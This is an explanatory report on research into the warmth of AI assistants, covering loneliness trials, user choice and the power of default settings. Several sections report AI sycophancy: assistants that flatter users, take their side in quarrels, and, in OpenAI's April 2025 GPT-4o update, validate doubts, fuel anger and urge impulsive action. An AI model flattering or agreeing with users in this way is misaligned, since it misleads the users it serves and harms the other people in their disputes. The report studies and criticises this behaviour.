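Very cold assistants had a drawback too. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it anyway. At λ = −1, 15.8% felt worse about the assistant afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at every other value. That is probably only a few dozen people, but it's easy to imagine being hurt by a formal brush-off after a month of conversations. The milder cold setting, λ = −0.5, had no such effect, which suggests that a company can offer a neutral assistant that doesn't seem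 to reject its users.

### Smaller changes in manner

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The engaging voice was more expressive in both what it said and how it sounded, so comparing it with the neutral voice is close to comparing two warmth settings.

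In their March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after allowing for time spent. In the revised version that October, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions, people who chose to talk for longer had worse outcomes, which in the March analysis included more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people.

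That link doesn't establish which came first, because lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Hedrih (2026) reported on the same research that loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots for company, and that this company may then make them lonelier.

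The MIT and OpenAI result doesn't contradict the λ trial. GPT-4o was already a friendly model, and the two voices probably differed much less than λ = −1 and λ = +1. A small effect would also be easy to miss with nine groups of about 109 people. If ChatGPT's three options are similar, differences in their effects on attachment may be just as hard to detect.

The same participants did change whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that tested warm training on small models) reports that the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The shift towards AI was about 12 points among people assigned personal topics and 10 among those who talked about whatever they liked.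 There was no shift among people assigned impersonal topics.

People whose assistant more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. People who shared more problems were also more likely to prefer AI, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant's warmth changed their preference or their own openness prompted the warmth.

Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may come from the assistant agreeing with users more. Before the λ trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that their model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so participants with a friendlier assistant probably also had a more agreeable one.

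In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agreement separately from tone. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent no less time with others. But they felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this comparison probably made them less satisfied.

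The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But it is what one would expect if friends seem like hard work compared with a listener who is always agreeable. A warmth setting that left sycophancy unchanged might avoid this effect.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

The best evidence in favour of warmth comes from shorter studies. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) directly compared several versions of a chatbot in single 15-minute conversations. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat one reduced it most, by about as much as talking to another person.

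De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to the friendly bot every day for a week. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. It also declined gradually over the week, but so did loneliness in a control group that didn't use the bot. The researchers suggest the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring.

Relief after a conversation is valuable, especially on a bad evening, but it doesn't seem to build up over weeks. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a two-week study that gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks: chatting with Sam, a bot designed as an ideal caring friend; texting another first-year student they didn't know; or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and eased bad moods better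 than journaling, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely.

Replika, a popular companion app, did no better. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with it or play word games every day for three weeks. It found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The word games were more habit-forming than Replika, which suggests that companion apps aren't necessarily addictive, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect.

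Students have plenty of people around them, and the UBC experiment's senior author thinks AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults. A New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a fall in loneliness (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

The largest trial of 2026 had the most discouraging result. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov puts the total number of participants at 12,365. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone.

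This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the λ trial, perhaps because the two studies made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared people who all talked to an assistant equally often, while Fréget and colleagues compared people who had been asked to confide in an assistant with people who hadn't. The harm may come more from the conversations themselves, or from what they replace, than from the assistant's manner.

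An experiment that took AI assistants away from users supports the idea that assistants replace human contact. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the assistants with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group, but an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

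Most of these users had treated ChatGPT as a tool. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics they had discussed with it. Some described asking family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked the assistant for, such as recipes and ideas for work. Setting warmth to Less wouldn't bring those exchanges back, because a cool assistant can replace a colleague's advice as easily as a warm one can.

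Warmth could still add to the problem by making people talk to the assistant for longer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the neutral one for 5.6. The difference is small, and the participants were completing a daily task. Only a company with usage records can tell whether people who select More spend longer with its assistant over a year.

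### Assigned doses and chosen ones

In all the trials that varied the assistant's manner, researchers chose the setting for each participant, whereas a menu lets users choose for themselves. Random assignment lets Kirk and colleagues conclude that λ caused the differences, and a company can use such results to predict what would happen if it made the assistant friendlier for everyone. The results are less useful for predicting what would happen to people who choose More, because they may be lonelier than average or simply fonder of friendly machines.

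Choice also affects how people experience the conversation. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about something emotional, then assigned the partner at random. People rated five minutes with the AI above five minutes with a human on every measure only if they had preferred the AI. Yet an automated check found the AI equally empathetic towards both groups. Someone who selects More may therefore get more out of the same warm words than a participant who didn't choose them.

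The conversation also changed whether people wanted to talk to an AI or a human next, whatever they had chosen at first. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would pick an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The human partners were strangers, and people might well choose differently if the alternative were a friend.

People with a menu can turn down the warmth if they find an assistant too gushing, which participants in the λ trial could not do. That should spare them the irritation of λ = 1. But if they choose the setting they find most engaging, and the trial's averages apply to them, they will end up near λ = 0.5, where attachment was also highest.

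## Who chooses the warmest setting, and is the choice good for them?

OpenAI has not published how many people select More, or what happens to them afterwards. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people compared assistants and chose one, and from studies of who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

### What people pick after trying the alternatives

In May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues reported five studies of sycophantic AI, including the three-week trial in which people with a sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives. In the last study, 500 Americans briefly discussed a personal situation with three assistants, which were labelled only A, B and C and had the same instructions on tone. One affirmed the user's views, one was neutral and one questioned them. Participants then chose the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to,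 and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

People who chose the warmest assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant tended to praise its objectivity.

The other studies help explain the appeal. The researchers asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. Yet when another 391 people talked to an assistant, those with the sycophantic version reported more of the same emotional support and recognition than those with the neutral one, and no more practical help.

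Among 592 people, those who had one such conversation with the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). In the three-week trial, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic assistant narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It didn't make people feel better understood by others or more willing to admit that they might be wrong.

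Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a menu of styles is unlikely to protect users from sycophancy, because many will pick the sycophantic style. This is a good argument against offering that style but a weaker one against a warmth setting, because the participants chose between levels of agreement while the tone stayed the same. The argument would apply fully only if the More setting also made the assistant more likely to agree with users, as warmth does in some models. Participants also had just three exchanges with each assistant, and 227 of the 500 did not choose the sycophantic one.

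### Flattery in a quarrel

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel, flattery can also hurt the other person involved, who had no say in the setting. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them. Those given the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers 9% higher and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

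In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined quarrel, and the effects on their judgement were larger. They also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the flattering version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as the opposite. They had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some participants may have disliked being scolded. The 54.6% figure is better evidence of what people prefer, because a neutral assistant was also available.

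In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also tested warmth by writing each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like, the other warm and informal. The warm style made no detectable difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make peace or how likely they were to return. Flattering content affected all three. This suggests that people come back more for agreement than for tone, although reading one reply about an imagined problem is very different from months of conversation.

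People can also fail to notice that an assistant is flattering them. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the flattering and critical versions as equally objective. In the article's example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Someone who selects More for a kinder tone could get more such agreement without realising it.

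### What people do with sliders

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real personality menu by giving 60 people a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders, each with five levels. Participants set all eight sliders before each of three conversations and could move one after each reply. No slider controlled warmth itself, but participants said that raising Decency turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful", and that raising Vibrancy made it feel "warmer".

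In the emotional task, participants talked through a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich chasing them around their old high school. Most began with a supportive, engaged chatbot. By the end, 58% had settled on a profile high in helpfulness, depth, engagement and decency, which the researchers call a "Highly Capable Supportive Partner".

In another task, participants talked about a stressful deadline that was causing anxiety and poor sleep. Of these, 47% ended with a lively, supportive partner and 38% with a steady assistant that was low on most traits except helpfulness. Even people with the same upsetting problem can want quite different manners from an assistant, though these participants were only imagining the problem.

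During the nightmare conversation, 63% of participants moved the sliders back and forth in response to what the chatbot wrote. But someone who selects More on a bad evening may still have it months later, when they would no longer choose it.

Participants also seemed to trust the chatbot. Before the study, they rated their trust in automated agents in general at 3.57 out of 5, and afterwards they rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85. Many described it in human terms, such as a "close friend", and the researchers think this human-likeness partly explains the trust. But the two ratings measured different things, and the study had no group without sliders, so it can't show that having sliders increased trust. A quarter of participants said that moving the sliders had little effect, which makes it even harder to attribute the trust to them.

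If later studies confirm that control increases trust, warmth settings will have an extra risk. Users could trust an assistant more because they made it warmer themselves, even where the added warmth causes it to make more mistakes.

### When approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a company can go wrong by relying on what users like in the moment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

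OpenAI then tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of its launch tests tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the model back solely because of its expert testers' unease. It sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began withdrawing the model the day after that. It has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

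The ratings and the trial both recorded people's reactions before any harm had time to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

Letting users set the warmth doesn't solve the problem OpenAI had identified, because a person who tries More for an evening and keeps it is also relying on short-term feedback. A personal setting is still safer than a bad update in one respect, since a bad choice affects only that user's assistant, whereas the update changed the model for everyone. But OpenAI would be repeating its mistake if it took More's popularity as proof that the setting was good for people.

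### Who looks for emotional conversations

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the largest study of emotional use of ChatGPT. They used programs to detect emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that no person had to read the text. They concentrated on about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people almost never showed any given cue. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide most of what happens to these people.

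The study also has good evidence of self-selection. In ordinary use, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. If the same people also choose More, its users will have more emotional conversations than other users even if the setting has no effect on them.

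Changing a setting isn't necessarily a sign of emotional need, though. Phang and colleagues found that people who had filled in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a text box for telling it how to respond, showed emotional cues about as often as people who had left the box empty. But someone might use custom instructions just to get shorter answers, so choosing More for warmth could still be a stronger sign of emotional need.

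Loneliness plays some part. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start generally showed more emotional cues in their conversations. People with less social contact also used ChatGPT for longer, but differences in social contact accounted for less than 1% of the variation in use (r = −0.09).

Attachment style may matter too. Fang and colleagues found that participants who tended more strongly to become attached to others, or to avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the trial, after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. People who had previously used companion apps became more dependent on ChatGPT. These findings were exploratory, and the same people might not choose a warm setting.

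Studies of companion apps also link attachment to distress and frequent use. Xie and Pentina found in 2022 that distressed and isolated Replika users could become attached to it if it gave them emotional support, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). The same paper cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which frequent users were more attached, and more attached users had higher wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. In the three-week Replika trial, people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with other people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

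The loneliest users, however, are not necessarily the most attached. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mainly as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness. The survey was taken at one point in time, so some people may have been lonelier before they formed the bond. About three-quarters of the participants named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, so such bonds aren't confined to companion apps.

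Some people come to see a chatbot as a companion without setting out to find one. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 46.8% of the chatbot users who did not name companionship as their main purpose still described the relationship in terms of companionship. A provider that asked users why they wanted the More setting would miss many of the people who had come to see the assistant as a friend.

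### One user in a thousand

The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day before its retirement were probably numerous, because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI didn't give a number, but Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at over 400 million a week in early 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 400,000 people. Using the 800 million users that Simo cited in November 2025, it is 800,000. Both estimates are rough. Fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week, but more people would have chosen GPT-4o at least once in a month than on any one day.

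The 0.1% figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because only paying users had that option. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Paying users who never opened the model menu also hadn't necessarily rejected GPT-4o.

But not everyone who chose GPT-4o wanted warmth. Some had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work to a newer model. The figure doesn't measure how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed. OpenAI also hasn't reported how many GPT-4o users were among the 0.15% who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment.

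A company can reasonably retire an old model that only one user in a thousand wants, but such a small share is a weaker reason to dismiss possible harm. If warmth harmed 1% of 400,000 people, it would harm 4,000.

### How choice changes the harm

An invented example shows how self-selection can make a setting look both safer and more dangerous. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that a very warm setting harms 15% of vulnerable users and 2% of the rest. If the company imposes the setting on everyone, the number of people harmed is:

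0.15 × 100 + 0.02 × 900 = 15 + 18 = 33, or 3.3% of users

Now suppose the company makes the setting optional, and 40% of the vulnerable users and 8% of the rest choose it. That is 40 + 72 = 112 people, and the number harmed is:

0.15 × 40 + 0.02 × 72 = 6 + 1.44, or about 7 people, which is 6.6% of those who chose it

Letting people choose the warmest setting, rather than giving it to everyone, reduces total harm by more than three-quarters but doubles the rate of harm among those who use it. Vulnerable users make up about 81% of those harmed, compared with 45% when everyone has the setting. Not offering the setting would prevent those seven cases of harm, but nobody would get its benefits.

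The example so far assumes that vulnerable people choose without knowing how the setting will affect them, but some may be able to predict this well. Suppose the setting would help 50 of the 100 vulnerable users, harm 15 and make no difference to 35. The table shows what could happen when 40 of the 100 choose it. The last column also includes the 72 other users who choose the setting, which harms 2% of them.

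| How vulnerable users choose | Helped | Harmed | No difference | Rate of harm among all 112 choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no idea how it will affect them | 20 | 6 | 14 | 6.6% |
| Mostly when it will help them | 35 | 1 | 4 | 2.2% |
| Mostly when it will harm them | 18 | 12 | 10 | 12.0% |

If people choose well, the rate of harm is lower than the 3.3% expected if everyone had the setting. If they are drawn to what harms them, the rate is almost four times as high. The same number of vulnerable people choose the setting in all three cases, so a company can't tell the cases apart just by counting who uses it.

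There is some evidence that people choose well. In the experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues, people who preferred to confide in an AI also rated the conversation more highly than one with a human stranger. Fang and colleagues reported that in the 28-day trial, people who were highly emotionally dependent early on ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. A warm manner may therefore suit some people who look vulnerable. But the researchers first measured dependence a week into the trial. They also compared the engaging voice with text, so the benefit may have come from the voice and not its warmth.

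The studies of flattery are evidence for the worst case, because people preferred the assistant that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. But that assistant agreed with them, and a warm style alone didn't have the same effect.

Vulnerability may also matter less than the example assumes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. If every user had the same 3.3% risk from a warm setting, about four of the 112 choosers would be harmed.

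### What providers would need to publish

Providers could start by publishing how many people use each setting, how long they keep it and how often they turn it back down. They could also report how people who choose More differed beforehand from people who don't, for example in hours of use, emotional cues in their conversations and answers to a voluntary survey on loneliness. OpenAI has already collected similar data for the study by Phang and colleagues, though not about the warmth setting. Such data would show who chooses More, but not whether More is good for them. If they were lonelier than other users six months later, they might have been just as lonely without it.

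To find out, a provider could run a trial with volunteers who have asked for More. It would give a random half of them the setting immediately and the rest after a delay. Before the second group got the setting, the provider would compare the two groups' loneliness, mood, dependence and time with other people. The difference would be the effect of the setting on people who want it. The provider could then run the same trial with volunteers who had not asked for More, and compare the setting's effect in the two trials among people who were equally lonely at the start.

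If the More setting helped the people who had asked for it and harmed similar people who hadn't, that would be strong evidence that users choose well. The opposite result would suggest that wanting the setting is a warning sign. In the invented example, a trial among vulnerable people who asked for the setting would show harm to 15% of them if they had chosen with no idea of its effects, 2.5% if they had chosen well and 30% if they had chosen badly.

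A trial of this kind would need thousands of people to detect less common harms, and recruiting them is much easier for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a university. Phang and colleagues have suggested a related experiment, in which researchers would require some users to personalise ChatGPT or forbid them from doing so. They also warn that 28 days may be too short for changes in wellbeing to show up, so the delay would probably need to last at least a few months.

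## How much does the default setting decide?

OpenAI chooses how warm ChatGPT is for users who never open the Personalization menu. Research on defaults suggests that many people keep the default, even when few of them would have chosen it. If that holds for AI assistants, the warmth of the "Default" setting affects far more people than the warmth of the "More" setting.

### Why people stay with a default

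The classic example comes from 401(k)s, the retirement savings plans that American employers offer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began enrolling new employees automatically after years of having them sign up themselves. Employees could still leave the plan or change its terms. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new hires, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

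The default that enrolled new hires in the plan also kept many of them at the contribution rate and in the investment fund that the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. In many cases this cost them part of the employer's matching payment. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that, in their simulations, the default could leave employees with lower total savings after a few years than a plan that made them decide.

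*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people keep defaults: changing them takes effort, they seem like advice, and people judge losses against them.

Keeping a default takes no effort, while changing ChatGPT's warmth takes less than a minute. To lower it, users open the profile menu, choose Personalization, set Warmth to Less and save (Komando, 2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*). Most of the effort is probably in learning that the menu exists and deciding which setting one wants.

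People also take a default as advice. Some employees in the pension study seem to have taken the company's choice of fund as a recommendation. A ChatGPT user could just as reasonably assume that OpenAI tested several degrees of warmth and made the best one the default. People are less influenced by a default when they distrust whoever set it.

Finally, people compare alternatives with what they already have, and a loss usually matters more to them than a gain of the same size. For someone used to a friendly assistant, choosing "Less" warmth means giving up some kindness. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness fit this pattern, because they came from people used to GPT-4o. A newcomer might have found GPT-5 pleasant. A company that makes its default warmer may therefore find it hard to reverse the change, because existing users will feel the loss even if new ones don't.

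### How strong is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, with an option selected in advance, with an opt-in version in which people had to select it themselves. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average with opt-out − average with opt-in) / standard deviation

The average effect size (d) was 0.68, which is large for such a simple intervention. In yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. For example, if 40% of people would sign up for something on their own, about 67% would stay signed up if they were enrolled by default.

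The results varied widely. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two. Effects were larger in consumer choices and where the default looked like advice or the status quo. The effort needed to switch made no measurable difference to the size of the effect, but few of the experiments made switching much harder. Governments sometimes make it much harder. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

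Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The evidence on nudges has a serious problem because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked than ones that didn't, so the average of published results can be far too high. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect size of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, it was 0.62.

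Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful experiments are missing. The overall average effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, this group averaged 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

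Those numbers cover a group that also includes nudges such as changing the range of options on offer, so they aren't estimates for defaults alone. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were about as sceptical of nudges in general but named defaults as an exception. However, they cited Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent finding. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies, and one check raised the estimate to 0.80, but they warned that such checks can mislead when results vary as much as theirs did.

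Researchers also dispute what an average near zero means. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrected averages depend on assuming that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero needs about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the method implies many unpublished failures, which may exist. But it could also be that most nudges have tiny effects and a few have large ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average d of 0.26.

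The clearest check on publication bias comes from two large American "nudge units", which gave researchers the results of all their trials, successful or not. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reports that the average nudge in those 126 trials changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in published academic studies. If the effect of defaults shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 27 points to a little over four. This assumption is pessimistic because the trials covered many kinds of nudge. Even so, an effect of that size among a billion users would change the behaviour of more than 40 million people.

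Studies that look at defaults separately give mixed results. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* describes an analysis of 78 attempts to reduce meat-eating in canteens and restaurants. Changing the default was the only kind of nudge that worked, though only 12 of the 78 attempts used it. *Framing the Default* found that the default had little or no effect on decisions about changing jobs and taking medication. *The Limits of Defaults* suggests one reason. In its experiments, defaults mattered when people decided quickly and hardly at all when they took longer.

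Defaults probably affect what people choose, though less on average than the published studies suggest. The effect is probably strongest when people give the choice little thought. Few people are likely to think hard about how warm their assistant is, and many may not know that they can change it. Participants in default experiments usually had the choice in front of them, whereas ChatGPT users have to look for the setting.

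### How many people change an assistant's settings?

The most revealing figures from OpenAI concern a different choice. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, had to select one. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began sending some questions to a reasoning model automatically. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on what happened to the share of users who used a reasoning model each day:

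| Users | When they had to select it | After automatic routing began |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus (paid) | 7% | 24% |

On a typical day before the change, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use one of the main features they were paying for, though some may have had no difficult questions that day. Altman gave the figures on 10 August 2025, only days after the launch, when many people were trying the new model out of curiosity. But a rise of at least sevenfold among free users is hard to explain unless the default caused much of it.

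OpenAI reversed the change for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan that December. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, they now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they manually selected Thinking. OpenAI said it had done this "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo suspected that it wanted to save money and expected many people not to notice; these explanations could both be true. OpenAI also stopped sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with people in distress, to the reasoning model, partly because it thought the new Instant model could handle them. Comparing the share of free users who used reasoning before and after that December would be a useful second test of how much the default decides.

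A change of default can also help people who would never have asked for it. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for all users, the new model made 62% fewer factual errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Lenny's Podcast at the launch of GPT-5 that average users probably don't think about which model they have.

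There is less evidence on personality settings. *Offscript (2025)*, a paper about whether models follow custom instructions, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use them. Komando offered a believable anecdote in October 2026, writing that "almost nobody I know" had touched ChatGPT's style settings, which had been available for ten months.

In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,071 British and American adults who had used social AI, a category that included ChatGPT, whether they had personalised an assistant in a lasting way, for instance with custom instructions or by creating a character. Only 213, or 20%, said yes, and 16 of those had misunderstood the question. The share of all ChatGPT users who have changed the warmth setting is likely to be well below 20%, because the question covered much more than warmth and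 the participants came from a website for paid surveys, where people are probably more comfortable with software than the average user.

Some people who had customised an assistant said they wanted emotional support or companionship, while others wanted reliable answers or more pushback. Some users who change the default may therefore be choosing the "Less" option.

### A restriction or a reminder

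Social media companies have set defaults for teenagers, with very different results. In 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for every user under 18. When the hour is up, teenagers can keep watching by entering a passcode. According to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported in October 2024, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day before the tool to 107 minutes with it.

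In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke EU law. It said the app's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok rejected the findings.

Instagram's Teen Accounts, introduced in September 2024, look far more successful. They make teenagers' accounts private and restrict who can message them and what they see. Instagram's owner, Meta, announced in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept these restrictions, but users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. The figure leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves and would be a better test of the default. It also excludes teenagers who gave a false age and never had a Teen Account.

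TikTok's limit is on by default, but it only interrupts. Teenagers have to decide every day whether to stop, when they most want to continue, and they can get past the limit with one quick action. Instagram's restrictions stay in place without any further decision, and a younger teenager can't remove them alone. Teen Accounts also include a reminder to leave the app after an hour, but this works much more like TikTok's limit, and the 97% figure doesn't show that teenagers obey the reminder.

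A default degree of warmth resembles the pension plan more than either of these. It shapes every reply, requires no action and stays in place until the user changes it. TikTok's minute and a half is therefore weak evidence that a cooler default would achieve nothing. It is stronger evidence that a pop-up suggesting a break from a very warm assistant would do little, since a person enjoying the conversation can close it in a second. Whether people keep limits they set for themselves is a separate matter, and so are laws that fix a default for children.

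Even a lasting default affects people with a strong preference less. The users who demanded GPT-4o back would have quickly found a warmth setting. A cooler default would mostly affect people who don't mind much either way, so it would be a mild measure, but it may not reach those most attached to a warm assistant.

### A billion users

OpenAI's models have more than a billion active users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. At that scale, a default can harm more people than a much riskier option. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant has exactly a billion users and 5% of them change its warmth, half to More and half to Less. Suppose also that, compared with the safest setting the company could have chosen, Default harms an extra 0.1% of its users and More harms an extra 1%. Default would then harm an extra 950,000 people,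 and More an extra 250,000.

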